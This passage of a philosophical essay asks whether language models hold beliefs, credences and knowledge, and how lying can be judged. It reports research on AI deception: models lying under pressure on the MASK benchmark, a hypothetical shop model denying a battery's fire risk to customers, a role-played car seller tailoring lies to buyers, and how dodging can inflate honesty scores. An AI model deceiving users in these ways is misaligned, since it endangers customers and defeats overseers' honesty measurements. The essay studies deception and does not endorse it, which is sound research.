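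The tests also have different standards. Smolin and Wilder let the data determine where each model switches, so a model that is consistently too cautious still counts as predictable. Pal and colleagues expected the bets to fit the stated numbers directly. The tasks differ too. The facts about a kidney patient are all in the prompt, and the model only has to judge them. In a trivia question the model has to judge its own memory, and deciding to search means overriding its learned habit of answering. A model could therefore have a usable degree of belief about the patient and still act badly on its confidence when a tool is available.

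Yamin's results fall between the two. They suggest that strong models' choices are guided by something close to, but not exactly, the number they state. Wilder worked on both studies, so it would be useful for researchers with no stake in the method to replicate the results.

The disagreement about the rules of probability is smaller than it looks, because people often break those rules and we still say they have beliefs. A philosopher who defines credences as probabilities would have to say that incoherent models have no credences. Someone who thinks belief is whatever guides action can say that models have degrees of belief but express them badly in numbers.

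The simplest way to decide between the results would be to run Pal's experiments on the models that did best for Smolin and Wilder. Researchers could infer z for a trivia answer from several questions about it, then test whether z predicts when the model searches and when it gives in to a user. If it does, the older models failed because they lacked the ability. If z predicts bets and screening decisions but not searches, then what looks like one degree of belief guides only some actions, which a dispositionalist would count as another case in between belief and its absence. Replacing the market odds in the betting prompt with a fixed bet would show how much of the remaining failure came from deference to those odds.

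### The battery case

In the shop example, the Minimal Assent Connection would only capture the denial the owner asked for. If the customer asks for a percentage, the model may give one that fits the denial.

Choices that the instruction doesn't cover are more informative. Suppose the shop's staff ask whether to pay £20 a year for a fireproof cabinet, which would prevent a loss of £20,000 if a battery caught fire. Judged on money alone, the cabinet is worth buying if the chance of a fire in any year is above 20/20,000, or 0.1%. A tester can vary the price. If the model recommends the cabinet at £20 but not at £40, its advice fits a credence between 0.1% and 0.2%. That is small, but we wouldn't expect this advice from a model that took fire to be impossible. To check that the model doesn't recommend the cabinet whatever is stored in it, the tester could also ask about a shelf of pencils.

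If the model changes its advice at the same prices with and without the owner's instruction, the instruction has probably changed the model's statements but not its belief about how likely a fire is. If the model stops recommending the cabinet, whatever the price, the instruction may have changed that belief too.

Degrees of belief also complicate the question of lying, because the traditional definition requires the speaker to believe that her statement is false but doesn't say how strongly. If the model is 98% confident that the battery can burn, its denial clearly meets this condition. If it is 50% confident, it neither believes the denial nor quite disbelieves it. A human assistant who was equally unsure but said flatly that the battery cannot catch fire would be claiming a certainty she didn't have, and the customer would be right to feel misled, whether or not we called it a lie.

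## Belief, acceptance, supposition and pretense

A defence lawyer can build her case on her client's innocence without having decided whether he is innocent. A mathematician who wants to prove that there is no largest prime number can begin by assuming that there is one. An actor can say on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark. None of them believes the claim, but none is lying. A language model might also state a claim, and even reason from it, without believing it.

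### Four attitudes

Belief responds to evidence, and we can't adopt it at will. If someone offered you £100 to believe that it is raining, you could say that you did, but your belief would still depend on what you saw out of the window. Beliefs also don't normally change with what we are doing.

The philosopher L. J. Cohen contrasted belief with acceptance. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), he held that to accept something is to adopt a policy of treating it as a premise, in some or all contexts, without judging it to be true. We can do this at will and for practical reasons. For example, scientists accept Newton's mechanics where it is a good enough approximation, though they know a better theory has replaced it.

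Michael Bratman stressed that acceptance depends on context. In one of his examples, a man thinks that a chair and a tall ladder are equally likely to be in good condition. He takes it for granted that the chair is sound when he uses it, but not that the ladder is, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse. So he accepts only one of the claims, though he believes both to the same degree. Robert Stalnaker used "acceptance" more broadly, to mean treating a proposition as true for one reason or another. On his usage, belief is one kind of acceptance, and assuming something for the sake of an inquiry is another.

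Supposition and pretense are also voluntary and temporary, so what separates them from Cohen's acceptance is mostly what we do with the proposition:

| Attitude | Does it answer to evidence? | Can we adopt it at will? | Does it vary with the purpose? | What we do with the proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes | No | No | Rely on it wherever it matters |
| Acceptance | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Plan and act on it within some task |
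| Supposition | No | Yes | Yes | Work out what would follow from it |
| Pretense | No | Yes | Yes | Speak and act as if it were true, within a game |

A lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent files real motions on that basis, whereas a mathematician drops a supposition as soon as it leads to a contradiction. A child who pretends that a mud pie is food doesn't swallow it.

These attitudes can also coexist. The lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty. So if we learn that someone accepts a claim, we still don't know whether she believes it.

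AI researchers sometimes use "acceptance" in a different sense. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent accepts a statement if it acts as though it were certain that the statement is true. A tester can apply this definition without speculating about minds. But the lawyer in court may act the same way as someone convinced of her client's innocence, so we would have to observe the lawyer elsewhere to tell them apart.

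### Which attitude a model's words express

It isn't obvious what it would mean for a model to adopt an attitude at will, but we can ask whether its attitude changes on request, without new evidence.

If a user asks for a story about a moon made of cheese, the model writes as if there were such a moon and stops when the story ends. This is closest to pretense. In a debate exercise, a model that argues for closing all zoos will argue for keeping them open a minute later if asked, so at most it accepts the position for the length of the exercise. But a debater's audience expects the facts she cites to be true, so the exercise doesn't excuse inventing a statistic about elephant deaths. Some developers' rules for their models similarly distinguish sincere statements from performed ones.

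A system prompt can call for any of these attitudes. If it gives a shop's opening hours, the model has no other source for them and good reason to believe them. If it tells the model to treat every customer as a business customer, it calls for acceptance. If it tells the model to be a pirate, it calls for pretense. All three reach the model in the same way, so we can't tell from their position in the text which attitude results.

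Models seem to recognise such differences in other speakers. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compared how models interpret a speaker called Robin with several possible rules about what she may say. The best match was a rule on which Robin asserts only what she believes, but can say other things when she reads aloud, teases someone or misspeaks. This doesn't show that models follow the same rule themselves.

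We would most expect a model's words to express belief in plain conversation, but the philosopher Fintan Mallory thinks that even there users engage in make-believe. According to *Chatbot apologies* (2025), he holds that users treat a chatbot's output as testimony within a kind of game, much as we can use Orion to give directions without thinking there is a hunter in the sky. This may describe some users, but people playing a game usually know that they are. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be conscious.

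### The role-play view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is always playing a part. They focus mainly on base models, which, given an opening description of a helpful assistant, continue the text as that character would. The conversation can then change which character the model plays. In early 2023, for example, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to declare its love for them and to threaten them. The training text contains many rejected lovers and rogue computers for a model to imitate.

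Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object, the player asks yes-or-no questions, and when the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. Someone who had really thought of an object would name the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues think a model similarly keeps open a range of characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

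On this view, the model has no character of its own, and it is "role-play all the way down". Someone who tricks a chatbot into abusing her has brought out another character rather than exposed what the model is really like. The model has no beliefs, though its characters can appear to have them.

Shanahan and colleagues still distinguish several ways a model can say something false. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. It is playing a truthful person with outdated information, and it will give much the same answer every time. If it is making something up, its answers will vary. If someone has prompted it to sell overpriced cars, it is playing a deceiver and has to fit its story to the listener. It will mislead a buyer who doesn't know the car's age about the age, and another buyer about the mileage. A tester can expose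 the deception by playing both buyers.

The game of 20 questions is weaker evidence than it seems. The player asked for an arbitrary choice, and the chatbot had not made one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it could have done so by recording the object in a hidden note. Models that reason in writing before they answer can now do this. The chatbot's failure to settle on an object also doesn't show that it is unsettled about facts. If we ask for the capital of France and regenerate the answer, we keep getting Paris.

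### The chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, accepts that chatbots have beliefs but denies that they tell us anything. He starts from Dennett's view that a system has whatever beliefs we need to ascribe to it to predict its behaviour. He asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, who married in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv. It said that Balzac was there on his wedding day, and that Sally, who wanted to see where he was married, should go to Berdychiv. Although it said in another trial that the wedding was in Paris, Frankish thinks we could have predicted the consistent answers only by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, and that by the same reasoning it has millions of other beliefs.

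Frankish is much less willing to ascribe desires to chatbots. Dennett's method is to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs, and a chatbot has no need that it could satisfy by informing or warning us. Frankish explains its replies by comparing it to a chess computer, whose moves we can explain by supposing that it simply wants to play chess. A chatbot, he says, wants to play the "chat game". The player receives a text and has to produce a reply that would be cooperative in a human conversation, meaning one that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction.

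So the model says that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it wants to play the game and believes that this is a good move. It believes this partly because it believes that Balzac did marry there. But it hasn't asserted anything, just as a chess computer that attacks a bishop hasn't threatened anyone.

Frankish contrasts this with the way people use sentences. Someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, will not eat the crackers. He thinks chatbots have the machinery for this kind of reasoning but make no further use of the results.

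That was a fair description of a chatbot that only chats, but a coding agent works out why a test failed and then rewrites the program. Frankish ascribes richer desires to people because their talk is connected to everything else they do, and the same argument supports ascribing more desires to agents that act. The single desire he ascribes to models, to play the game, also explains less once instructions can change the rules. Whatever a model writes will be a good move under some set of rules, so the desire to play predicts nothing until we know which rules the model is following.

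### Does pretense need a pretender?

Keeling and Street describe two friends, Roberta and Callum, who play the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. If Cadenza starts to lecture on the equations of fluid flow, Roberta may step out of her role to discuss what the game allows. She can do this because she has her own beliefs about the Queen and wants the game to go on. Those beliefs and desires explain the Queen's behavior.

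If a model has no beliefs or desires, it is unclear what could play Roberta's part. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes this a central objection to the role-play view. He compares three ways of thinking about chatbots:

- **Mindless machines.** It is false that chatbots have mental states, and we shouldn't speak as if they did.
- **Mere role-players.** It is false, but speaking this way helps us to understand and predict them, as it does with characters in a novel. Shevlin builds this position from the work of Shanahan and colleagues, who are more cautious about what models really have.
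- **Minimal cognitive agents.** Chatbots may literally have some beliefs, desires and intentions, though perhaps few other mental states.

Shevlin thinks that the role-play framework explains some odd behaviour well. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending business in the company's offices, Claude wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It makes more sense to see this as part of a shopkeeper's role than as the model's considered view that it could wear clothes.

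We can predict what fictional characters will do because authors and actors, who have minds, decide how they behave. If there is no mind behind the chatbot, we need another reason why treating it as a believer works so well. One possible explanation is that text can make sense without anyone planning it, as in the Surrealists' game "exquisite corpse", where each player adds to a text or drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits base models, which drift from voice to voice. It fits current assistants less well, because they keep a steady character, take in new information and pursue goals with tools.

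Shanahan and colleagues could reply that a model simulates characters and doesn't pretend to be them. A storm simulation doesn't pretend to be a storm, and we don't attribute beliefs about the weather to it. So a model could simulate characters without having any beliefs of its own, even if pretending requires them. This seems right, but it weakens the comparison with actors. An actor has other beliefs of his own, which is why we don't take his lines as his beliefs. If a model has no others, its character's steady judgments are the best candidates for the model's beliefs, and we can no longer dismiss them as mere pretense.

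Playing a character also takes information that the character lacks. A model that plays Darwin and denies having heard of DNA has to register in some way that Darwin would not have known about it, a fact Darwin himself could not have had in mind. This state of the model is not part of the performance, but whether it is a belief depends on one's theory of belief.

The difference between playing a character and having beliefs shrinks further when the character can use tools and its actions have real consequences. Suppose an actor playing a doctor began to examine real patients, order blood tests and change the treatment when the results came back. We would say that he had beliefs about his patients, whether or not he considered himself a real doctor. An agent that edits real files while playing an assistant is in much the same position. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that the distinction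 between acting for oneself and role-playing an agent that does so starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play affects the world. For example, a user who is tricked into sending money to a bank account loses it even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler.

Shevlin thinks a model's states could fall somewhere between beliefs just like ours and no beliefs at all. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet they don't work out who did it or why. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that such delusions lie halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin similarly proposes describing a model's states along several dimensions, such as how they respond to evidence, how widely the model reasons from them and whether they have any emotional weight.

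### What changes when a model plays a part

If a model had no settled view behind its characters, we would expect to find no disagreement with Darwin inside it while it played him. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, play ten historical figures and five typical people of past periods.

For each character, they collected 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They used a truth probe to score the claims on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert each claim in character, challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

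The model took on the roles easily. With only a system prompt, it gave the character's identity as its own every time. But prompting hardly affected what the probe detected, and neither did training the model on 300 questions answered in character. A longer procedure, which trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself in the role, had more effect. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on bad medical advice until it became malicious in general. The results for Llama were:

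| Training | Rise in probe score for the false claims | Stood by a claim when challenged | Reasoned from a claim elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that made the model malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The malicious model's rise of 0.28 covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the other two figures also cover claims on other subjects.

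The model with the lighter training seems to have been pretending. It backed down after one mild challenge, often while still speaking as the character. It stood by the character's true beliefs 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't simply giving in to every challenge. After the longer training, the model came closer to believing what the character believed, and it denied modern facts much more often. Its probe scores rose only a little while its behaviour changed a great deal, so testers who used only one of these measures would have reached different conclusions depending on which they chose.

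The result is evidence against role-play all the way down in this model, since something in it still marked Darwin's errors as errors. But Llama had been posttrained. Shanahan and colleagues mostly set posttraining aside, and they say it is unclear how far their view applies to posttrained models. The researchers who used the probe also warn that it may respond to how plausible a statement sounds.

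A prompt alone may sometimes lead a model into pretense. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a test from MASK, an evaluation for detecting lies, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent whose facility has been breached. When the President asks whether the documents are safe, the model describes its own "ramrod straight" posture and then assures him that they are. Someone trying to deceive the President would not narrate their own posture, so the model was probably writing fiction. When a tester followed up such prompts with "You can stop roleplaying now", Gemini models almost always returned to describing themselves as Gemini.

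The models behaved differently when the system prompt said that they were Qwen, a model from another company. It was then very hard to get them to drop the claim, but "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. This would make sense if the models treated the plain statement as evidence, since a model has little else to go on about its own identity, whereas "pretend" implies that the claim is false. The follow-up is an imperfect test because an obedient model may just go along with being told that it has been playing a role.

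### The battery case

The shop's assistant is in nearly the same situation as the car seller that Shanahan and colleagues describe. They would say that the model is playing either a deceiver or a sincere but misinformed assistant, and that it literally believes nothing about the battery. For Frankish, the denial is a move in the chat game under rules that the owner has changed. On his view, the model may believe that the battery can burn, but it has asserted nothing and so has not lied. If the model is one of Shevlin's minimal cognitive agents, it could have lied.

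A speaker can lie, act a part and follow an accepted premise at the same time. A human assistant might accept for the purposes of her job that the battery is safe, while believing that it isn't. If she tells a customer that it is safe in order to convince the customer, she is lying. Playing a part doesn't excuse speakers whose audience doesn't know about it, since confidence tricksters play parts too. The model's role affects whether it is lying only if the model takes the customer to be part of a fiction.

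We could test whether the model has accepted the owner's claim that the battery can't burn by giving it a job for the shop that no customer will see, such as booking a courier for a crate of batteries. If it declares them as a fire hazard, it was treating the claim only as something to tell customers. If it books an ordinary parcel, it has either accepted the claim or come to believe it. Showing it a laboratory report of battery fires would help us tell which. If it believed the claim, it should change its mind, but if it had only accepted the claim, it might agree that the battery can burn and still rely on the claim when working for the shop.

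To tell acting from lying, we could vary whether the customer is real. In some copies of the conversation, the model would learn that she is a colleague practising for a sales job, and in others that she is about to put the battery beside her child's bed. If it denies the risk to the colleague but warns the mother, it was acting. If it denies the risk to both, it may only be repeating the owner's line. But if it also fits its excuses to what each real customer doesn't know, it is deceiving them as a dishonest salesman would, even if the salesman is a character it is playing.

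## Whether language models know things

Few people find it odd to say that a chatbot knows the capital of Peru, and AI researchers write freely about what models know and don't know. People are more reluctant to say that a chatbot believes something. But philosophers usually think that knowing something requires believing it and meeting further conditions. If they are right, language models can know things only if they have beliefs.

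### What knowledge is

On the traditional analysis, someone knows that p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. she believes that p, and
3. she is justified in believing that p.

The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that it doesn't exclude all luck. In a well-known example like Gettier's, John mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is standing where he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field.

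A language model could be in John's position. Suppose its training text names a woman as health minister. After training ends, she resigns, and a month later she takes the job again. The model names her correctly, based on good sources, but it is right only by luck.

Reliabilists, such as the philosopher Alvin Goldman, hold roughly that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can therefore know that there is a cup in front of her without being able to defend the claim. This makes reliabilism attractive as an account of knowledge in animals and machines, but most reliabilists still think that knowing something requires believing it.

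Timothy Williamson rejects attempts to explain knowledge as belief plus other ingredients. He takes knowledge as basic and explains belief in terms of it, so that believing something is, roughly, treating it as if one knew it. But he too holds that anyone who knows something believes it.

### From knowing to believing

Hofweber and colleagues consider a short argument that language models have beliefs. It says that models know things about the world, and that knowing something requires believing it. They reject this argument as too simple because its first premise confuses what a model knows with what we learn by using it. A dictionary, for example, can teach us what words mean without knowing what they mean.

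Unlike a dictionary, a chatbot can use the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru to advise a diplomat on what clothes to pack, even when nobody has written that advice before. This makes it more plausible that the model knows the fact. But it is also direct evidence that the model believes the fact, so arguing from knowledge to belief adds little. A skeptic who accepts that knowledge requires belief can also reverse the argument and conclude that models know nothing because they believe nothing.

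### Knowledge without belief

Models might know things without believing them. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, who is sure he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth died, he feels he is guessing but gets many of them right, and it turns out he once learned them. Radford thought Jean knew the date of Elizabeth's death without believing it.

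*Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) tested a similar case on people with no training in philosophy. Kate has memorised a date for an exam, but she panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, and writes "1603" thinking it is a guess. Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, 37% said yes. In another case, Ben keeps driving towards the closed bridge. 67% said he knew it was closed and 50% said he believed it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Across all five cases, 77% said the person knew and 41% said the person believed.

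One explanation, which goes back to Gilbert Ryle, is that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to act and think accordingly. A juggler can know how to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, on this view, someone who can recall that a bridge is closed, but tends not to, knows that it is closed without fully believing it.

Language models often seem to have the capacity without the tendency. A model may give the right answer to a careful question but fail to use the same fact when writing a long report. On this account, the model knows the fact but is at best in between believing and not believing it. The short argument from knowledge to belief therefore fails at its second step.

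Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate believes the date all along. A carefully packed glass is still fragile even though it won't break when struck, and Kate likewise still has her belief even though panic hides it. They first asked the same people whether Kate knew the date and whether she believed it, and just over half said that she knew it but didn't believe it. When they added to the second question that "believe" meant still having the date stored in her memory, whether or not she could recall it, 61% said that she both knew and believed it.

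That wording comes close to telling people what to answer. But Rose and Schaffer also tried a subtler version, which kept the plain question about Kate but first asked about Dave, a student who had learned the date and was asleep during the exam. This reminded people that someone can believe a thing without thinking about it. The largest group, 47%, then said Kate had both knowledge and belief. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and argues that philosophers shouldn't take for granted that knowledge requires belief.

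Applied to language models, Rose and Schaffer's reply saves the second step of the argument but somewhat weakens the conclusion. They define belief as information that is available to a mind to endorse. If the definition didn't require a mind, a dictionary would have beliefs. Because it does, we have to show that a model can endorse something, which is much of what the skeptic denies.

### Justification and luck

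Another objection is that even if models have true beliefs, they have no justification for them. A model can't look at Mongolia, so how could it have evidence about the country's capital?

Cappelen and Dever reply that models do have evidence. If we tell ChatGPT the colour of our car and then ask what colour it is, its evidence is what we told it. They don't think the same explanation works for Ulaanbaatar, because the model couldn't yet understand English during training, and you can't tell something to a listener who doesn't understand you. A trained model also rejects much of what its training text said. They suggest that the model's inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" is itself evidence for it. We can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical before we can say what is wrong with it, because long exposure to the language has trained our ear. Training might give a model a comparable sense of what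 is true.

The comparison with grammar is imperfect because what fluent speakers find grammatical largely determines what is grammatical in their language, while Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia whatever anyone is inclined to say. A model can also be strongly inclined to give a date that it has made up. Its inclinations are good evidence only where they are usually right, so the reply depends on the model's reliability.

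Evidence should also affect the model's confidence in the right way. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested this by giving models different kinds of evidence along with a question. The models were confident and accurate when given true and relevant evidence, but inconsistent when given conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy, though it shouldn't make someone who knows a fact less sure of it.

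### Which method is reliable?

Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about capitals and 40% of questions about obscure dates. To judge whether it knows that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar, a reliabilist has to say which method produced the answer before she can say how reliable that method is. This standard difficulty for reliabilism is known as the generality problem.

Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about capitals and 40% of questions about dates. If its method is "answering factual questions", its reliability depends on what people happen to ask. It gets 89.5% right if 900 of 1,000 questions are about capitals and the rest are about dates, but 45.5% if the numbers are reversed. It would be absurd if the model stopped knowing the capital of Mongolia because historians had started asking it about dates. But if the method is "answering this very question",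 a model that always gives the same answer is either 100% or 0% reliable, and every consistent lucky guess counts as knowledge.

"Answering questions about capitals" seems about the right category for measuring reliability, but a better one would follow differences in how the model arrives at its answers. Suppose that out of 100 obscure dates, the model recalls 30 from training and gets 27 of those right, then guesses the other 70 and gets 13 right. Its overall score is 40%, but recall is 90% reliable and guessing about 19%, so a reliabilist could say that the model knows the 27 dates and got the 13 right by luck.

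Researchers may be able to distinguish recall from guessing by examining a model's internal computation. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) cites work that does this, and evidence that it is feasible for some models. A simpler check is to remove the part of the question that the answer depends on. If a model still gives the right year for a battle when the question no longer names the battle, it was probably guessing.

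### Knowledge defined for machines

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, propose distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it responds well enough to a wide range of prompts. It has worldly knowledge if it does so by using a world model, an internal structure that preserves the causal structure of real things. People use a world model when they judge that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball.

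Yildirim and Paul put that question to GPT-4 ten times, and it answered correctly every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube, it wrongly said eight times that the cube on the sphere was easier. They suggest that it may have compared how plausible the phrases sounded, which works for common phrases and fails for rare ones. Newer models may well get both questions right, but the example shows how a model can answer correctly without understanding balance.

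Yildirim and Paul grant that models have instrumental knowledge, and think that models may recover some worldly knowledge too, since a compact picture of the world helps to predict text. Their evidence for worldly knowledge was modest. Outside small domains such as Othello, one study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how models represent colours and how people perceive them.

The distinction shows that "know" is ambiguous in the short argument. Models clearly know things in the instrumental sense, but Yildirim and Paul think philosophers mean worldly knowledge when they say that knowing involves believing. The argument works only if models have worldly knowledge, and good answers alone don't show that they do.

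Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. Using Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model, they showed that whether a model counts as knowing something depends on the definition. The model said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. One strict definition requires a knower to believe everything that follows from what she knows and nothing that conflicts with it. By that definition, the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals. By the traditional analysis it did, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals. It also passed a pragmatic test, which requires only that the belief mostly lead to correct predictions about related matters.

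The strict definition is too strong. No mathematician believes everything that follows from what she knows, and many people who know about the platypus would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models know things now and 54% said that they don't. The computer scientists were split, 34% to 31%, with slightly more saying yes. More of them also thought that such models could know things in theory (55%, against 24% of the philosophers). The most popular definition in both groups was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, meaning that the knower aims at the truth and reaches it as a result. This definition raises again the question of whether training gives a model truth as its standard.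 The survey is from 2024, so the answers about models "now" concern much weaker systems than today's.

### When the wording changes the answer

A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Under an influential test that Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019, this model knows the capital of Germany, because it only has to complete a single sentence correctly. Later researchers required the right answer in every paraphrase. Many people would also fail that standard, since someone can get a question wrong in legal prose that they would answer easily in conversation.

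It matters more why the model got the answer right. Perhaps it has stored the fact but the odd wording keeps it from using that fact, as panic kept Kate from recalling the date. On the capacity account, it then knows that Berlin is the capital, though it may not fully believe it. Or perhaps it tends to name a country's largest city, in which case it was right by luck. We could find out by using the wording that worked to ask about countries whose largest city isn't the capital, such as Australia and Turkey. If the model answers "Sydney" and "Istanbul", it didn't know that Berlin was the capital either.

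### Learning from a model

A user who learns from a language model that Berlin is the capital of Germany may be learning it as she would from a witness, or as she would learn the temperature from a thermometer. We can learn from a thermometer because it is reliable, even though it knows nothing. A witness normally knows what she tells us and vouches for it, so we can ask how she knows and blame her if she was careless. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that models only simulate this kind of judgment, and that people and institutions must remain responsible for giving reasons and answering for errors.

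We can sometimes learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils come to know things that she doesn't believe. So a user may be able to learn from a model even if it has no beliefs, provided it is reliable on the subject.

A user also needs some way to tell when a model is reliable. A model that recalls 30 of 100 obscure dates and guesses the other 70 may get 40 right, but if it gives every answer in the same confident tone, the user can't tell which to trust. If it marked its guesses, she could learn from the rest. *The Polite Liar* (2025) judges a model's statements by whether their confidence matches the support the model has for them. A model that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to the tracking data fails this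 test, whether or not it has a mind.

### The battery case

After a fire, the customer might complain that the shop's assistant knew about the danger and told her otherwise. The model did say in the neutral conversation that the battery can catch fire. But if it would say this of any rechargeable battery, even one that engineers had shown to be fireproof, its answer about this one was correct without being knowledge. A tester could ask it about a few fireproof batteries. If it says that those won't catch fire, a reliabilist would say that it knows about the fire risk, provided that it believes the customer's battery can catch fire.

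On Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's account, the model could know that its statement was false even if the owner's instruction had made its behaviour too mixed for it to have a settled belief. It would then have told the customer something it knew to be false without clearly lying, because the traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to *believe* that her statement is false. That result is strange enough to count against either the account of knowledge or the definition.

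To mislead someone knowingly, a speaker must have the relevant knowledge, and it must affect what they say. Suppose a human assistant once read a report of battery fires, but goes blank in front of an impatient queue and says that the battery is safe. She knew about the fires in the way that Kate knew the date, but she didn't mislead the customer knowingly, because the report played no part in what she said. Before accusing the model of knowingly misleading a customer, we would want signs that the fire risk affected its reply. For example, it might praise the battery's warranty whenever the customer asks about heat, but answer the same question plainly about a battery that can't burn.

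## Judging honesty with and without belief

Suppose a shop's model says that a battery can catch fire when someone asks neutrally, but tells a customer that it can't. A tester can look for lies by setting up many pairs of conversations like these and counting how often the answers conflict. But a conflict is evidence of a lie only if the neutral answer shows what the model believes. Anyone who doubts that it does has to judge the model's statements by something else, such as the facts, the model's other answers, the documents it was given or the people who vouch for it.

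### How MASK works

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the traditional definition of lying, which includes conditions about belief and intention. It contains 1,500 situations in which a model has a reason to say something false. The researchers keep 500 of these private to detect whether a model has merely learned the public ones.

One question is whether visitors to the San Diego Zoo can see living woolly mammoths. For a yes-or-no question like this, the test has three steps:

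1. **Pressure.** The model answers once in a situation that rewards a false answer, for example while it drafts a press statement.
2. **Belief.** In neutral conversations, the researchers ask the question three times and add two related questions. If all the answers fit together, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.
3. **Comparison.** Another language model reads the replies and records whether each one commits to yes, to no or to neither. If the tested model commits to one answer under pressure and believes the other, that is a lie.

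Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs couldn't lie by their definition. They leave open whether models believe things as people do, and use "belief" to mean an answer that a model gives consistently when nobody is pressuring it. Larger models more often gave consistent answers when not under pressure, so this definition fits them better.

They tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the situations, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Their main finding was that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. They ranked 27 models by how much computing went into training them, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking by accuracy and −0.60 with the ranking by honesty, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

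These rates don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use, because the people who wrote the prompts were trying to get particular models to lie. A model's honesty score is the share of situations in which it doesn't lie, including those where it dodges the question or has no stable belief. Suppose a model gives its believed answer in 50 of 100 situations, contradicts it in 20, and dodges or has no stable belief in 30. Its honesty score is 80%, but it lied in 29% of the 70 situations where it had a belief and gave an answer. A model could therefore raise its score by dodging more questions or by becoming too erratic to have stable beliefs.

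Ren and colleagues also don't check in each case whether the model intended to deceive, because they built that intention into the situations. To test their labels, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role it had been playing, whether it had told the truth, and its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. This shows that GPT-4o could usually recognise its false statements later. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-4o believed when it made them, since any reader who knew the facts could have recognised them too.

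### Recent scores

Models now do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% when it reasons before answering. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 60.1%, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 44.5%.

Anthropic runs the public examples on its new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its results, gives scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 but less often than the other models in the comparison. Honesty has not improved steadily with newer models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complies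 when a system prompt asks it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges that the claim would do little harm.

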